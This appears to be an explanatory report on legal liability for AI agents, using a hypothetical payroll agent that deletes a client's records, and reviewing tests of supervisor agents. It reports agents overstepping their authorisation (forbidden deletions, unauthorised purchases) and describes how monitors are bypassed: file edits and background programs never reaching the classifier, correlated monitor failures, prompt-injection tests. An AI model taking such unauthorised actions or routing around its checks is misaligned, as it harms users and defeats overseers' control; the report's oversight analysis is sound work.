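Even a thorough investigation of the payroll loss might find that nobody did anything very wrong. Suppose the payroll company made nightly backups but a storage fault ruined them, the developer and the supplier tested their products as carefully as their competitors do, and the named owner was dealing with a more urgent alert. The client would still have lost $500,000. Supporters of new rules expect more losses like this as agents take on more work, and doubt that courts can deal with such losses by extending the law on negligence and defective products.

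### Machines that nobody fully controls

Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by explaining in the operating manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is therefore responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users have no reason to expect candles to explode.

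A machine that keeps learning after it is sold doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Some of these machines learn by trial and error, so a mistake doesn't prove that anyone built them badly. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for everything they do. Society must either stop using them, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

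Matthias thinks that having a human expert check the machine's decisions would not help. He gives the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every result, nobody would need the system. A supervisor agent avoids this difficulty because it can keep up with the task agent. But nobody can fully predict its decisions either, so by Matthias's reasoning it adds a second machine with the same problem.

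The argument is weaker for the payroll deletion than for the lift, because the payroll company could have made deletions reversible. Matthias's gap remains only where sensible precautions would also have failed, as in the version where the backups were ruined.

### Many contributors, each relying on the others

An older problem arises even without machines. Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to blame whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and did so by their own choice.

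Under that test, several people in the payroll case would probably be responsible for something. One employee wrote a vague instruction, someone else gave the agent access to client folders, and an engineer at the supplier decided what the supervisor agent should treat as permission. Each person's contribution may be too small to justify blaming them much or making them pay $500,000.

A supervisor agent can make this worse by giving each party a good reason to do less. Suppose a task agent should ask for confirmation before dangerous deletions but fails to in one case out of ten, and the supervisor agent also misses one in ten. If the two fail independently, one dangerous deletion in 100 gets through. The developer then learns that most customers have a supervisor agent, and cuts back on confirmations until its agent fails to ask in three cases out of ten. It expects three deletions in 100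 to get through (0.3 × 0.1) and considers that acceptable. The supplier assumes that task agents still ask as often as before, so it lets its supervisor agent miss three in ten and also expects three in 100 to get through. With both checks weakened, nine in 100 get through (0.3 × 0.3), almost as many as the ten that either check alone would originally have missed.

Each company made a defensible decision given what it knew, and neither would have found the problem by testing its own product. The payroll company may then have stopped using a clerk because it had two safeguards. A court could still say that each of them should have checked its assumptions about the others, but that is a lot to ask if the products change every few weeks. A supervisor agent narrows the gap in one respect, because its supplier took on the job of checking and can't easily claim that the deletion was outside its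 responsibility.

### Kolt on the limits of agency law

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the economics and law of delegation, which deal with what can go wrong when one person, the principal, gives work to another, the agent. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal, has some discretion over how to do it, and may not be loyal. AI agents raise the same problems. They can also create sub-agents, which a human agent may normally appoint only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. Kolt thinks this theory describes the problems well, but that its three usual remedies may not work on AI agents.

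Incentives work on people because people want money and fear losing it. An AI agent may have neither motive, and giving it interests of its own would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Agents also fail more often through incompetence than disloyalty. The payroll agent was carrying out its assigned task when it failed to recognise a current client's files, and a bonus would not have prevented that mistake.

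Human monitoring is too slow and expensive for agents that work at great speed. Kolt calls using AI agents to monitor other agents "promising", but "potentially perilous". The monitors can have the same faults as the agents they watch, and if monitoring leads people to trust agents more, a failure will do more damage. He adds that monitoring only identifies problems and does not prevent them, which is true of a supervisor agent that reviews work afterwards. A supervisor agent that blocks actions before they run can prevent problems.

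Enforcement has similar limits, since nobody can fine or imprison software. Its owner can switch it off, but this may be costly if a business depends on it.

These arguments show that the law can't discipline an AI agent the way it disciplines an employee, but they leave open whether it can discipline the companies behind the agent. Kolt directs his own proposals largely at those companies and groups the proposals under three principles.

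- **Inclusivity.** Developers should design agents to take account of people other than the user. A payroll agent would then give weight to the client's interest in keeping its records, even if its instructions never mentioned the client.
- **Visibility.** Companies and regulators need better information about what agents do, through measures such as agent identifiers, logs and more access for outside auditors.
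- **Liability.** The law should consider how well each company could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to put things right. If liability depended only on control, a company could escape it by controlling its agents less.

Kolt also questions the usual rule that people are liable only for foreseeable harm, because agents are so unpredictable. He considers holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, but worries that large developers would then leave specialised agents to smaller companies with less reliable products. Supervisor agents are specialised agents.

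Kolt offers lawmakers principles rather than a finished rule. In the payroll case, his liability test gives reasons to hold either the payroll company or the developer liable. The payroll company could probably have prevented the loss most cheaply, but the developer may have far more money.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Christina Lee of the University of San Diego sees a different gap. Agency law has no category for developers, who go on influencing an agent that is supposed to be working for someone else. Lee calls them "shadow principals" and would adapt the law's duties of loyalty to cover them. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would require agents for consumers to work under documented authorisation with clear limits. A similar rule for business agents might have prevented the payroll loss,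 since "clean up old files" sets no limits, but it would not by itself settle who pays.

### Herbosch's case for refining existing law

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that lawyers exaggerate how far AI upsets existing law, a habit he calls "technological exceptionalism". Negligence law requires only that people could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, and has never required them to predict the exact harm. The payroll company, for example, could have foreseen that its agent might delete the wrong files. This standard is a good legal answer to Matthias, because it requires much less control for liability than he does.

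Herbosch gives a similar answer on causation. A claimant might struggle to prove that a better AI system would have avoided the harm, since even good systems make mistakes. But courts have long faced this problem in medical cases, where a patient might have died even with proper treatment. Normally the claimant only has to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. Some courts go further and compensate patients for the loss of a chance.

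Suppose the payroll supplier had carelessly skipped some testing, and a properly tested supervisor agent would have caught 40 per cent of deletions like this one. Under the normal rule, the client would get nothing from the supplier, because the deletion would probably have gone through anyway. Under the loss-of-chance rule, the client could claim 40 per cent of its $500,000 loss, or $200,000. Courts apply that rule mainly to medical malpractice, and Herbosch suggests extending it to other harm from AI.

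Herbosch would also have American product liability law treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect. Liability is strict for manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, but liability for a faulty design usually depends on whether a reasonable alternative existed. Under his proposal, if the supervisor's training examples had wrongly labelled vague instructions as permission, its supplier could be liable however careful the supplier had been.

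Herbosch accepts that the deployer of a highly complex system, such as a self-driving car, can't make a fully informed choice about whether to rely on it. He also accepts that some systems benefit people who don't pay for them, as when safer cars protect cyclists. Making companies pay for all the harm could then discourage useful products. For such systems, he suggests spreading some of the cost through compulsory insurance or public subsidies. He also concedes that most victims outside medicine will still have trouble establishing causation, and that product liability doesn't cover purely financial loss.

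His refinements would change American law at least as much as many proposals for new rules. He thinks developers should, with some exceptions, be strictly liable for harm their agents cause, while a deployer's duty of care should rise with its knowledge of the system. Herbosch and Kolt disagree about how well traditional principles suit AI agents, but both would make developers answer for more than they do now.

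Herbosch defines his hard cases by complexity and by who benefits, not by the number of agents, so a supervised multi-agent system could be one only if it is complex enough. The payroll company had two agents and had chosen both, so its system may not qualify. For simplicity, Herbosch treats everyone who supplies the deployer as a single "developer", but he says the same principles would mostly divide liability among separate suppliers.

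That simplification leaves out the difficulty in the example of the two loosened checks. A single developer would clearly be responsible for how its own two products worked together, but two separate companies can each say that their product was reasonable. Srinivasan describes a harder case, where an orchestrator chooses other companies' agents as it works. Product liability has rules for faulty components, but they were written for manufacturers that decide in advance which parts to use, and in this case nobody chose the combination.

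The payroll client's main difficulty in holding the supplier responsible is that its loss is financial, a problem that long predates AI. Herbosch's argument that existing law can cope is weakest for such losses.

### Easier proof, and the directive the EU withdrew

A modest reform would keep the fault requirement but make cases easier to prove. The European Commission proposed this in its 2022 AI Liability Directive. If a claimant proved a company's fault, the court could in some circumstances presume that the fault had caused the AI system's output, unless the company showed otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where this causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

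The directive would have done little to help the payroll client. The client would first have had to prove that the supplier was careless, which is the hardest part of its case. National law would still have decided whether a company could claim for this kind of loss.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its February 2025 work programme. It explained that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the proposal and said it would consider making another or choosing a different approach. Axel Voss, who was steering the directive through the European Parliament, objected that the decision would benefit only big technology companies.

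Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests a presumption that would help more. If a claimant showed that an agent caused the harm by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the developer would be liable unless it proved that it had met the standard. If no standard existed, the developer would have to show that it had reasonable safeguards. The payroll client could use this rule if good practice required an agent to ask before permanently deleting files.

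Haykel also points out that American states differ widely in how they treat a victim's own carelessness. If the client should have kept copies of its records, how much it recovered on a $500,000 negligence claim would depend heavily on where it sued.

| Rule on the victim's own fault | Where it applies | Client 10% at fault | Client 50% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault bars the claim | 4 states and Washington, D.C. | $0 | $0 |
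| Fault reduces the award, however large the share | 12 states | $450,000 | $250,000 |
| Fault reduces the award, but 50% bars the claim | 10 states | $450,000 | $0 |
| Fault reduces the award, but 51% bars the claim | 23 states | $450,000 | $250,000 |

Haykel fears that developers will often be able to blame users for at least half the harm, which in some states would defeat the users' claims completely.

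### Strict liability

Strict liability for deployers would be the simplest rule to apply to the payroll case. The payroll company would owe the client $500,000 because its agent deleted the records, no matter how carefully the company had chosen the supervisor agent or whether the named owner had opened the alert. The company could then try to recover some of the money from its suppliers.

The European Parliament recommended a version of this in 2020 for high-risk AI. Operators would have had to carry insurance, and would have been liable even if they had been careful or the AI had acted autonomously. Liability for property damage and some economic losses would have been capped at €1 million. For other AI systems, probably including the payroll agent, operators would have been presumed at fault unless they proved otherwise. To avoid liability, the payroll company would then have had to show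 that it had chosen a suitable system and monitored it properly.

Strict liability for developers would give the client a richer defendant, but lawmakers would have to decide which developer was liable. The company that built the model, the company that built the task agent and the supplier of the supervisor agent all contributed to the deletion. Lawmakers could make all three liable for the whole loss and let them divide it among themselves, or put the main responsibility on the company whose agent took the harmful action. The law would also have to cover financial loss or lost business data explicitly, or the client could prove the rest of its claim and still receive nothing.

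### Compulsory insurance and what insurers cover now

Compulsory insurance, like the insurance most drivers must have, would protect the client if the payroll company could not afford to pay. But liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so if the payroll company owed nothing because it had been careful, its insurer would owe nothing. Compulsory insurance therefore works best together with strict liability.

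It also depends on insurers being willing to cover the risk, and some are trying to avoid it. Even before insurers began to worry about AI, the standard American general liability policy already excluded claims for lost or corrupted electronic data, so it would not have covered the payroll deletion. Since January 2026, the organisation that drafts the policy, owned by the data company Verisk, has also offered insurers optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

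The payroll company would be more likely to rely on professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in the services a business provides. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for such policies, which removes cover for claims arising from almost any use, deployment or development of AI. A payroll company with that clause in its policy would probably have to pay the client itself.

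Other insurers are selling coverage for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and examines a model before setting a price. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines insurance with audits of agents against a standard it developed. Also in 2025, the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims over AI tools that perform badly. It was designed to pay if the tool's performance had fallen below the level expected at the start. A supervisor agent that had always misread one vague instruction in ten would still be performing as expected, so the payroll deletion might not be covered.

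### A compensation fund

Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. A compensation fund would do this for harm from AI agents. The payroll client would only have to show that an agent had deleted its records and that the fund covered losses of that kind. Haykel cites the American programme for vaccine injuries, which has used money from the industry to pay more than $4 billion since the 1980s.

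The main practical difficulty is setting the contributions. If one in 10,000 companies that used agents caused a $500,000 loss each year, a levy of $50 per company would cover the claims. If the rate were one in 1,000, the levy would have to be $500. Nobody yet has good enough data to choose between rates like these, and Haykel recommends that the government start collecting reports of failures. If joining were voluntary, the companies with the safest agents might stay out to avoid paying for other companies' mistakes.

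A fund could also make companies less careful, since it would pay for harm they might have prevented. The American fund for oil spills reduces this problem by compensating victims when the polluter can't or won't pay, then trying to recover the money from the polluter. Under a similar fund, the payroll client would get its $500,000 early, and the fund would try to recover it from the payroll company and its suppliers.

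Haykel suggests starting with a pilot for a narrow group of cases, such as unauthorised payments by financial agents. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Few people would go to court over $31, even with a perfect case, so a fund may be most useful for small, common losses. The payroll client has enough at stake to hire a lawyer, and a clear rule making the payroll company liable might help the client as much as a fund would.

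## Whether supervisor agents catch enough to stand in for a person

An insurer setting a price, or a company deciding whether it still needs a clerk, has to know how often supervisor agents fail. Published miss rates range from under 1% of harmful actions to over 90%, largely because the tests used very different actions. Supervisor agents did far better than people clicking through routine prompts, but they do badly when an instruction is unclear about what the monitored agent may touch, as the payroll instruction was.

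### The suppliers' own tests

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's classifier, which has a fast filter and a slower second stage that rechecks what the filter flags.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
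| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses on overeager actions. With the filter alone, auto mode would have blocked about one harmless action in twelve.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, too few for a precise estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

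OpenAI's Auto-review caught 90.3 per cent of artificial overeager actions. In a separate test by Trębacz and colleagues, it denied 99.3 per cent of actions that resulted from hidden malicious instructions, counting only those that ran code or sent data out. When they added destructive deletions and data tampering, the kinds of harm closest to the payroll case, the rate fell to 90.2 per cent. They say Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

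Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to test the classifier by inserting artificial harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, its miss rate on these actions fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The classifier also improved on the cases that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode, so the supervisor agent had almost nothing to catch. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol give a better idea of what safeguards can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19 per cent of the time when it had full access to the computer, and about 6 per cent in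 Auto-review mode, which includes a sandbox.

An agent that deliberately tried to evade its supervisor might be harder to catch. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this kind of oversight is getting more difficult (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

### What the rates mean for 10,000 actions

Suppose the payroll company's agents attempt 10,000 actions a week, of which 20 would be harmful. With a miss rate of 17 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, the results would be:

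- harmful actions that get through: 20 × 0.17 = 3.4, or about 3
- harmless actions blocked: 9,980 × 0.004 = 39.9, or about 40

The supervisor agent would stop about 17 harmful actions a week. Roughly 30 per cent of its blocks would be correct, which is respectable when only one action in 500 is harmful. Given the confidence interval, from 2 to 6 harmful actions a week could still get through.

Whether three misses a week are acceptable depends on how much harm they do, which a miss rate doesn't measure. Each might waste only an hour if the company has good backups, but without any, one of them could be a deletion that costs a client $500,000.

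The company might do better with the fast filter alone. It would miss about 1.3 harmful actions a week instead of 3.4, but would block about 848 harmless ones instead of 40. At the earlier figure of $5 per interruption, the extra false alarms would cost about $4,040 a week and prevent about two harmful actions. The extra expense would be worthwhile if a harmful action cost more than about $1,900 on average. Anthropic chose its balance between missed harm and false alarms for a coding tool, where people can undo many mistakes, and the same balance could be wrong for payroll records.

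### Supervisor agents and people on the same commands

For a study Anthropic published in August 2026, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

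Anthropic gave the totals and the number of commands on which the tester and auto mode disagreed. The rest follows by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. At their usual refusal rate they would have caught about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people too. A company that required approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, instead of 937 with auto mode alone, a very small gain for a great deal of human effort.

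Tiredness explains only part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 5 per cent of the dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, but even early in a session they refused only about 17 per cent.

The study has weaknesses as a guide to the payroll case. Anthropic commissioned it and makes the product that did better. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval would not harm them. A payroll clerk who recognised the client's name would have had more reason to stop. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for auto mode to catch than a deletion that a vague instruction seems to permit.

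Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real users' sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the customers had agreed to let it use their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These users had something to lose, which answers one objection to the study with paid testers. But they chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and would shift if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

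Both comparisons involve people facing a long series of prompts. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. Plans may give people more to object to. Still, the difference suggests that people don't approve everything by habit, and that a company might get more from a clerk who reviews three important decisions a day than from one who reviews 300 commands.

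Nobody in these tests worked that way, so the results don't show that a supervisor agent matches a careful person, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. It still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and permanently deleting a client's records is at least as serious as many of those changes. The evidence is much stronger that a supervisor agent can replace a person who was approving nearly everything.

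### Why an independent stress test gave an 81 per cent miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. They made many of the instructions deliberately vague, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each task had some targets the agent was allowed to change and similar ones it had to leave alone.

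The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected a forbidden target. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, or 81 per cent. The 115 included 51 edits to project files, which auto mode does not send to its classifier. The classifier examined the other 91 forbidden actions and missed 64, or 70 per cent. It also blocked 22 of the 69 permitted actions it examined. Auto mode only slightly increased the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from about 30 per cent to 33 per cent.

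Ji and colleagues say that this does not contradict Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent, because the two tests measure different things. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents in ordinary work that somebody had recognised as problems, while the stress test concentrates on borderline cases. In some tasks the agent also couldn't find the usual command and edited the underlying files directly, which increased the number of actions the classifier did not check.

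Miss rates also depend on which actions a test counts as forbidden. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, on OpenAI's Codex and on Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. The three supervisor agents missed between 54 and 93 per cent of the forbidden actions. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so a person who saw only the same record would also have had to guess. For example, a request to delete old files from a range of projects did not say to delete only the user's own files.

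The 81 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode misses harmful actions in general, though it may be a better guide to cases like the payroll deletion. The employee never said that "old files" excluded the records of current clients, but an experienced clerk would have known. A company loses this unwritten knowledge of the business when it replaces a clerk with a supervisor agent.

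The catch rate for Codex's reviewer differed greatly between tests. It caught about 90 per cent of overeager actions in OpenAI's own evaluation and 7 per cent in Yang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different versions, and Yang and colleagues also set Codex to review commands inside the sandbox, which normally run without review. Supervisor agents can also judge the same case differently each time. Over three rounds with the same 24 forbidden actions, Claude Code's classifier missed 13, then 10, then 16.

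### Mistaking a vague request for consent

Anthropic's own misses had a similar cause. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to a project's code, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other examples, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to prevent this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

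Yang and colleagues instead changed the user's request by adding a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch, for example only files in the test environment that belonged to a certain person and project. They then resubmitted the same recorded actions to the supervisor agents, without carrying them out.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, with rules stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, with rules stated |
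|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Making a supervisor agent stricter normally reduces misses but increases false alarms, so reducing both at once is unusual. The rules also improved the task agents. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks from the beginning with the rules included, none of the three task agents attempted a forbidden action, so the supervisor agents had none to catch.

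Using a more powerful model as the supervisor was a less reliable remedy. Neither Codex nor Qwen Code missed fewer actions when it did. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused to answer at the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false alarms on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134 with the same model.

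Giving the supervisor agent more information helped only once it had the rules. The fact that a folder belongs to someone else is of little use without a rule that other people's folders are off limits. With the rules stated, adding the results of earlier tool calls cut the average miss rate across several models from 9 to 2 per cent. Anthropic removes those results to protect its classifier from instructions planted in them, which probably causes some misses.

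The supervisor agent still made some mistakes even when it recognised the problem. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and, separately, how risky it is. In one round with the rules stated, it rated 30 actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, and approved 16 of them. In most of its explanations, it mentioned that the effects were small or reversible.

These results support parts of the cases against both deployers and suppliers. The payroll company could have written "delete only our own files from before 2020, and nothing in a client folder". That instruction would probably have prevented the deletion, and only the company knew enough to write it. However, Yang and colleagues took their rules from the test's answers, so the rules were always complete and correct. A real employee will forget some, and the person who typed "clean up old files" may not have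 thought about clients at all.

A supplier is more responsible when its supervisor agent approves an action that the agent itself rated as poorly authorised. Suppliers could make the agent ask the user what a vague instruction covers. Yang and colleagues recommend this, but did not measure how often it would interrupt people.

### Actions that never reach the supervisor agent

A supervisor agent can't block an action it never receives. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode did worst on tasks that involved deleting stored files, where it let through 78 of 84 forbidden actions. In 49 of those cases the agent had edited or overwritten a project file, so the action never reached the classifier. The agent used whichever tool was available and wasn't trying to avoid the classifier.

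Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, examined the problem across many products. They listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and compared places to put a check, such as between the agent and its tools or inside the agent's own software. By their analysis, five of the routes can be checked only in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Combining several checks outside the kernel does not cover them.

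One such route is a program that keeps running in the background after the command that started it has finished. The payroll agent might set up a program that empties a folder every night. A supervisor agent could review the command that starts it and find nothing wrong, because the folder holds only temporary files. If someone moved client records into that folder a month later, the program would delete them without further review.

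A check in the kernel can record that a program deleted a file, but not what the user asked for or which tool call led to the deletion. It may also cover less than it could. When Toyoda and colleagues tested one product of this kind on 15 actions, it checked only seven, because it monitored only certain kinds of event.

The researchers ran only four of the 15 routes and worked out the rest by analysis. They classified Claude Code from its documentation without testing it. Their results cover whether a check takes place, not whether its decision is correct, so they do not provide a miss rate. But the results do show why a published miss rate can mislead a deployer. If a supervisor agent catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions it receives but receives only half of them, 55 per cent of all harmful actions get through. A supplier can find out much more easily than a customer which actions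 its product receives, and could publish the list.

### Steps that are harmful only in combination

Suppose one of the payroll company's agents moves a client's records into a folder called "archive", and another agent, which has orders to save space, empties the archive. Moving the records is harmless and emptying an archive may be routine, so a supervisor agent that judges each action separately could reasonably approve both, even though together they delete the client's records. ProbGuard tries to prevent this by estimating where a series of steps will lead, but it needs data from similar work.

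*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine and found that teams make such failures more likely. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

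The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even a perfect program would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore tested how much safety the agents would give up to save money.

Teams of agents did worse than single agents. In each team, one agent managed the others and divided the program into eight parts for them to write. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.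 A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, or to fix it if they did. On average across the models, teams scored 24 points below single agents, but only about 4 points below after adjusting for those three behaviours. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

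Of the remedies they tried, having other agents review each part of the work before accepting it did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A shared group chat did not reliably help either. The best results came from making one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with power to change any part of it, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. In a third set of tests, on consulting proposals, adding an independent agent responsible for ethics had a similar effect with an older Claude model.

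These teams were writing programs and proposals rather than deleting files, all the agents were Claude models, and the reviewers differed from a supervisor agent that checks tool calls. Still, the result is consistent with the argument for giving a human owner real authority. A reviewer that can only accept or reject one piece of work may be a poor substitute for someone responsible for the whole.

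### Blind spots that related models share

Some companies use the same AI product to do the work and to check it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, studied changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects on GitHub. AI reviewed 248,641 of these changes at least once, and in 208,145 cases a reviewer was the same product that had written the change.

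Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not test whether these reviewers shared the blind spots of the agents that wrote the code, because public records don't show which model did the work or which changes were faulty. Three of the four products they compared left 58 to 65 per cent more comments, on average, on changes written by the same product. Those changes may have been longer or more complicated, so the extra comments don't establish that the products were stricter with their own work.

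A model can be too lenient when it judges its own actions. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models more often failed to report risky or incorrect actions when the action appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Telling a model that the action came from the same model did not have this effect. A company can therefore avoid this particular bias by presenting the action to the supervisor agent in a fresh session. Tests can miss the bias, because suppliers often test supervisor agents on prepared examples, where it would not appear.

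Using a different model for the check helps less than one might expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of two models judging the same claims, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always made them together. Suppose a company has two supervisor agents that each miss a share *p* of harmful actions, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. The share that both miss is

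*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two supervisor agents each miss 17 per cent of what they should catch and their errors are unrelated, 2.9 per cent gets past both. With a correlation of 0.25, 6.4 per cent does, more than twice as much. The second agent is still useful, but a company that multiplied the two miss rates would badly underestimate its risk. According to the same research, choosing models from different families lowers the correlation, but the agents still miss some of the same things.

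Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same information. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to pay a supplier's invoice. Three strong models check the payment, but the paper counts them as one monitor because they all read the same invoice email.

The payroll company bought its supervisor agent from a different supplier, but the supervisor still failed because it relied on the same four vague words as the task agent. A third model reading those words might have made the same mistake. A simple rule that compared the folder's name with the company's list of current clients could have stopped the deletion however the models interpreted the instruction, because it would have used different information.

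## Whether using a supervisor agent changes what counts as reasonable care

The client's negligence claim would depend on what a reasonable company would have done in the payroll company's place, and a supervisor agent could affect that judgement in three ways. Running agents without one might be careless. Using one might excuse a company that took few other precautions. If a supervisor agent raises an alarm that nobody acts on, the company may be worse off than if it had never known about the problem. Courts have hardly begun to deal with AI agents, so the best guides are older cases about other safety measures.

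### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and T.J. Hooper were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. A radio forecast the evening before had predicted strengthening winds. By then four other tugs had taken shelter, partly because of a milder forecast earlier that day. The captains of the Montrose and the Hooper heard neither forecast. Their personal radios were broken, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

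In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held tugs liable for lacking working radios, even though only one company on their coast equipped its tugs with them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A radio was cheap, fairly reliable if maintained, and warned captains of dangers they could not learn about any other way. Strictly, the case was about whether the tugs were fit for sea, but American courts still cite it when a defendant in a negligence case relies on common practice.

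For coding agents, a supervisor agent is now much like those radios. Anthropic stopped charging customers on its individual and team plans for auto mode's classifier in August 2026. Cursor, whose coding agent deleted the PocketOS database, has launched a reviewer, also called Auto-review. A software company that let agents work with no check at all could hardly argue that the precaution was unknown or too expensive. It might point out that many others do the same, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in a mode that skips permission prompts, but under *The T.J. Hooper* common practice would not be a complete defense.

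The comparison is weaker for payroll work, where there is much less evidence that supervisor agents are reliable. Also, a captain who heard a forecast still had to decide what to do, whereas a supervisor agent makes the decision itself and may get it wrong. A company that relies on whatever checks its employees happen to have switched on, without finding out whether those checks work, is in much the same position as the owner of the tugs with broken radios.

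### Comparing the cost with the risk

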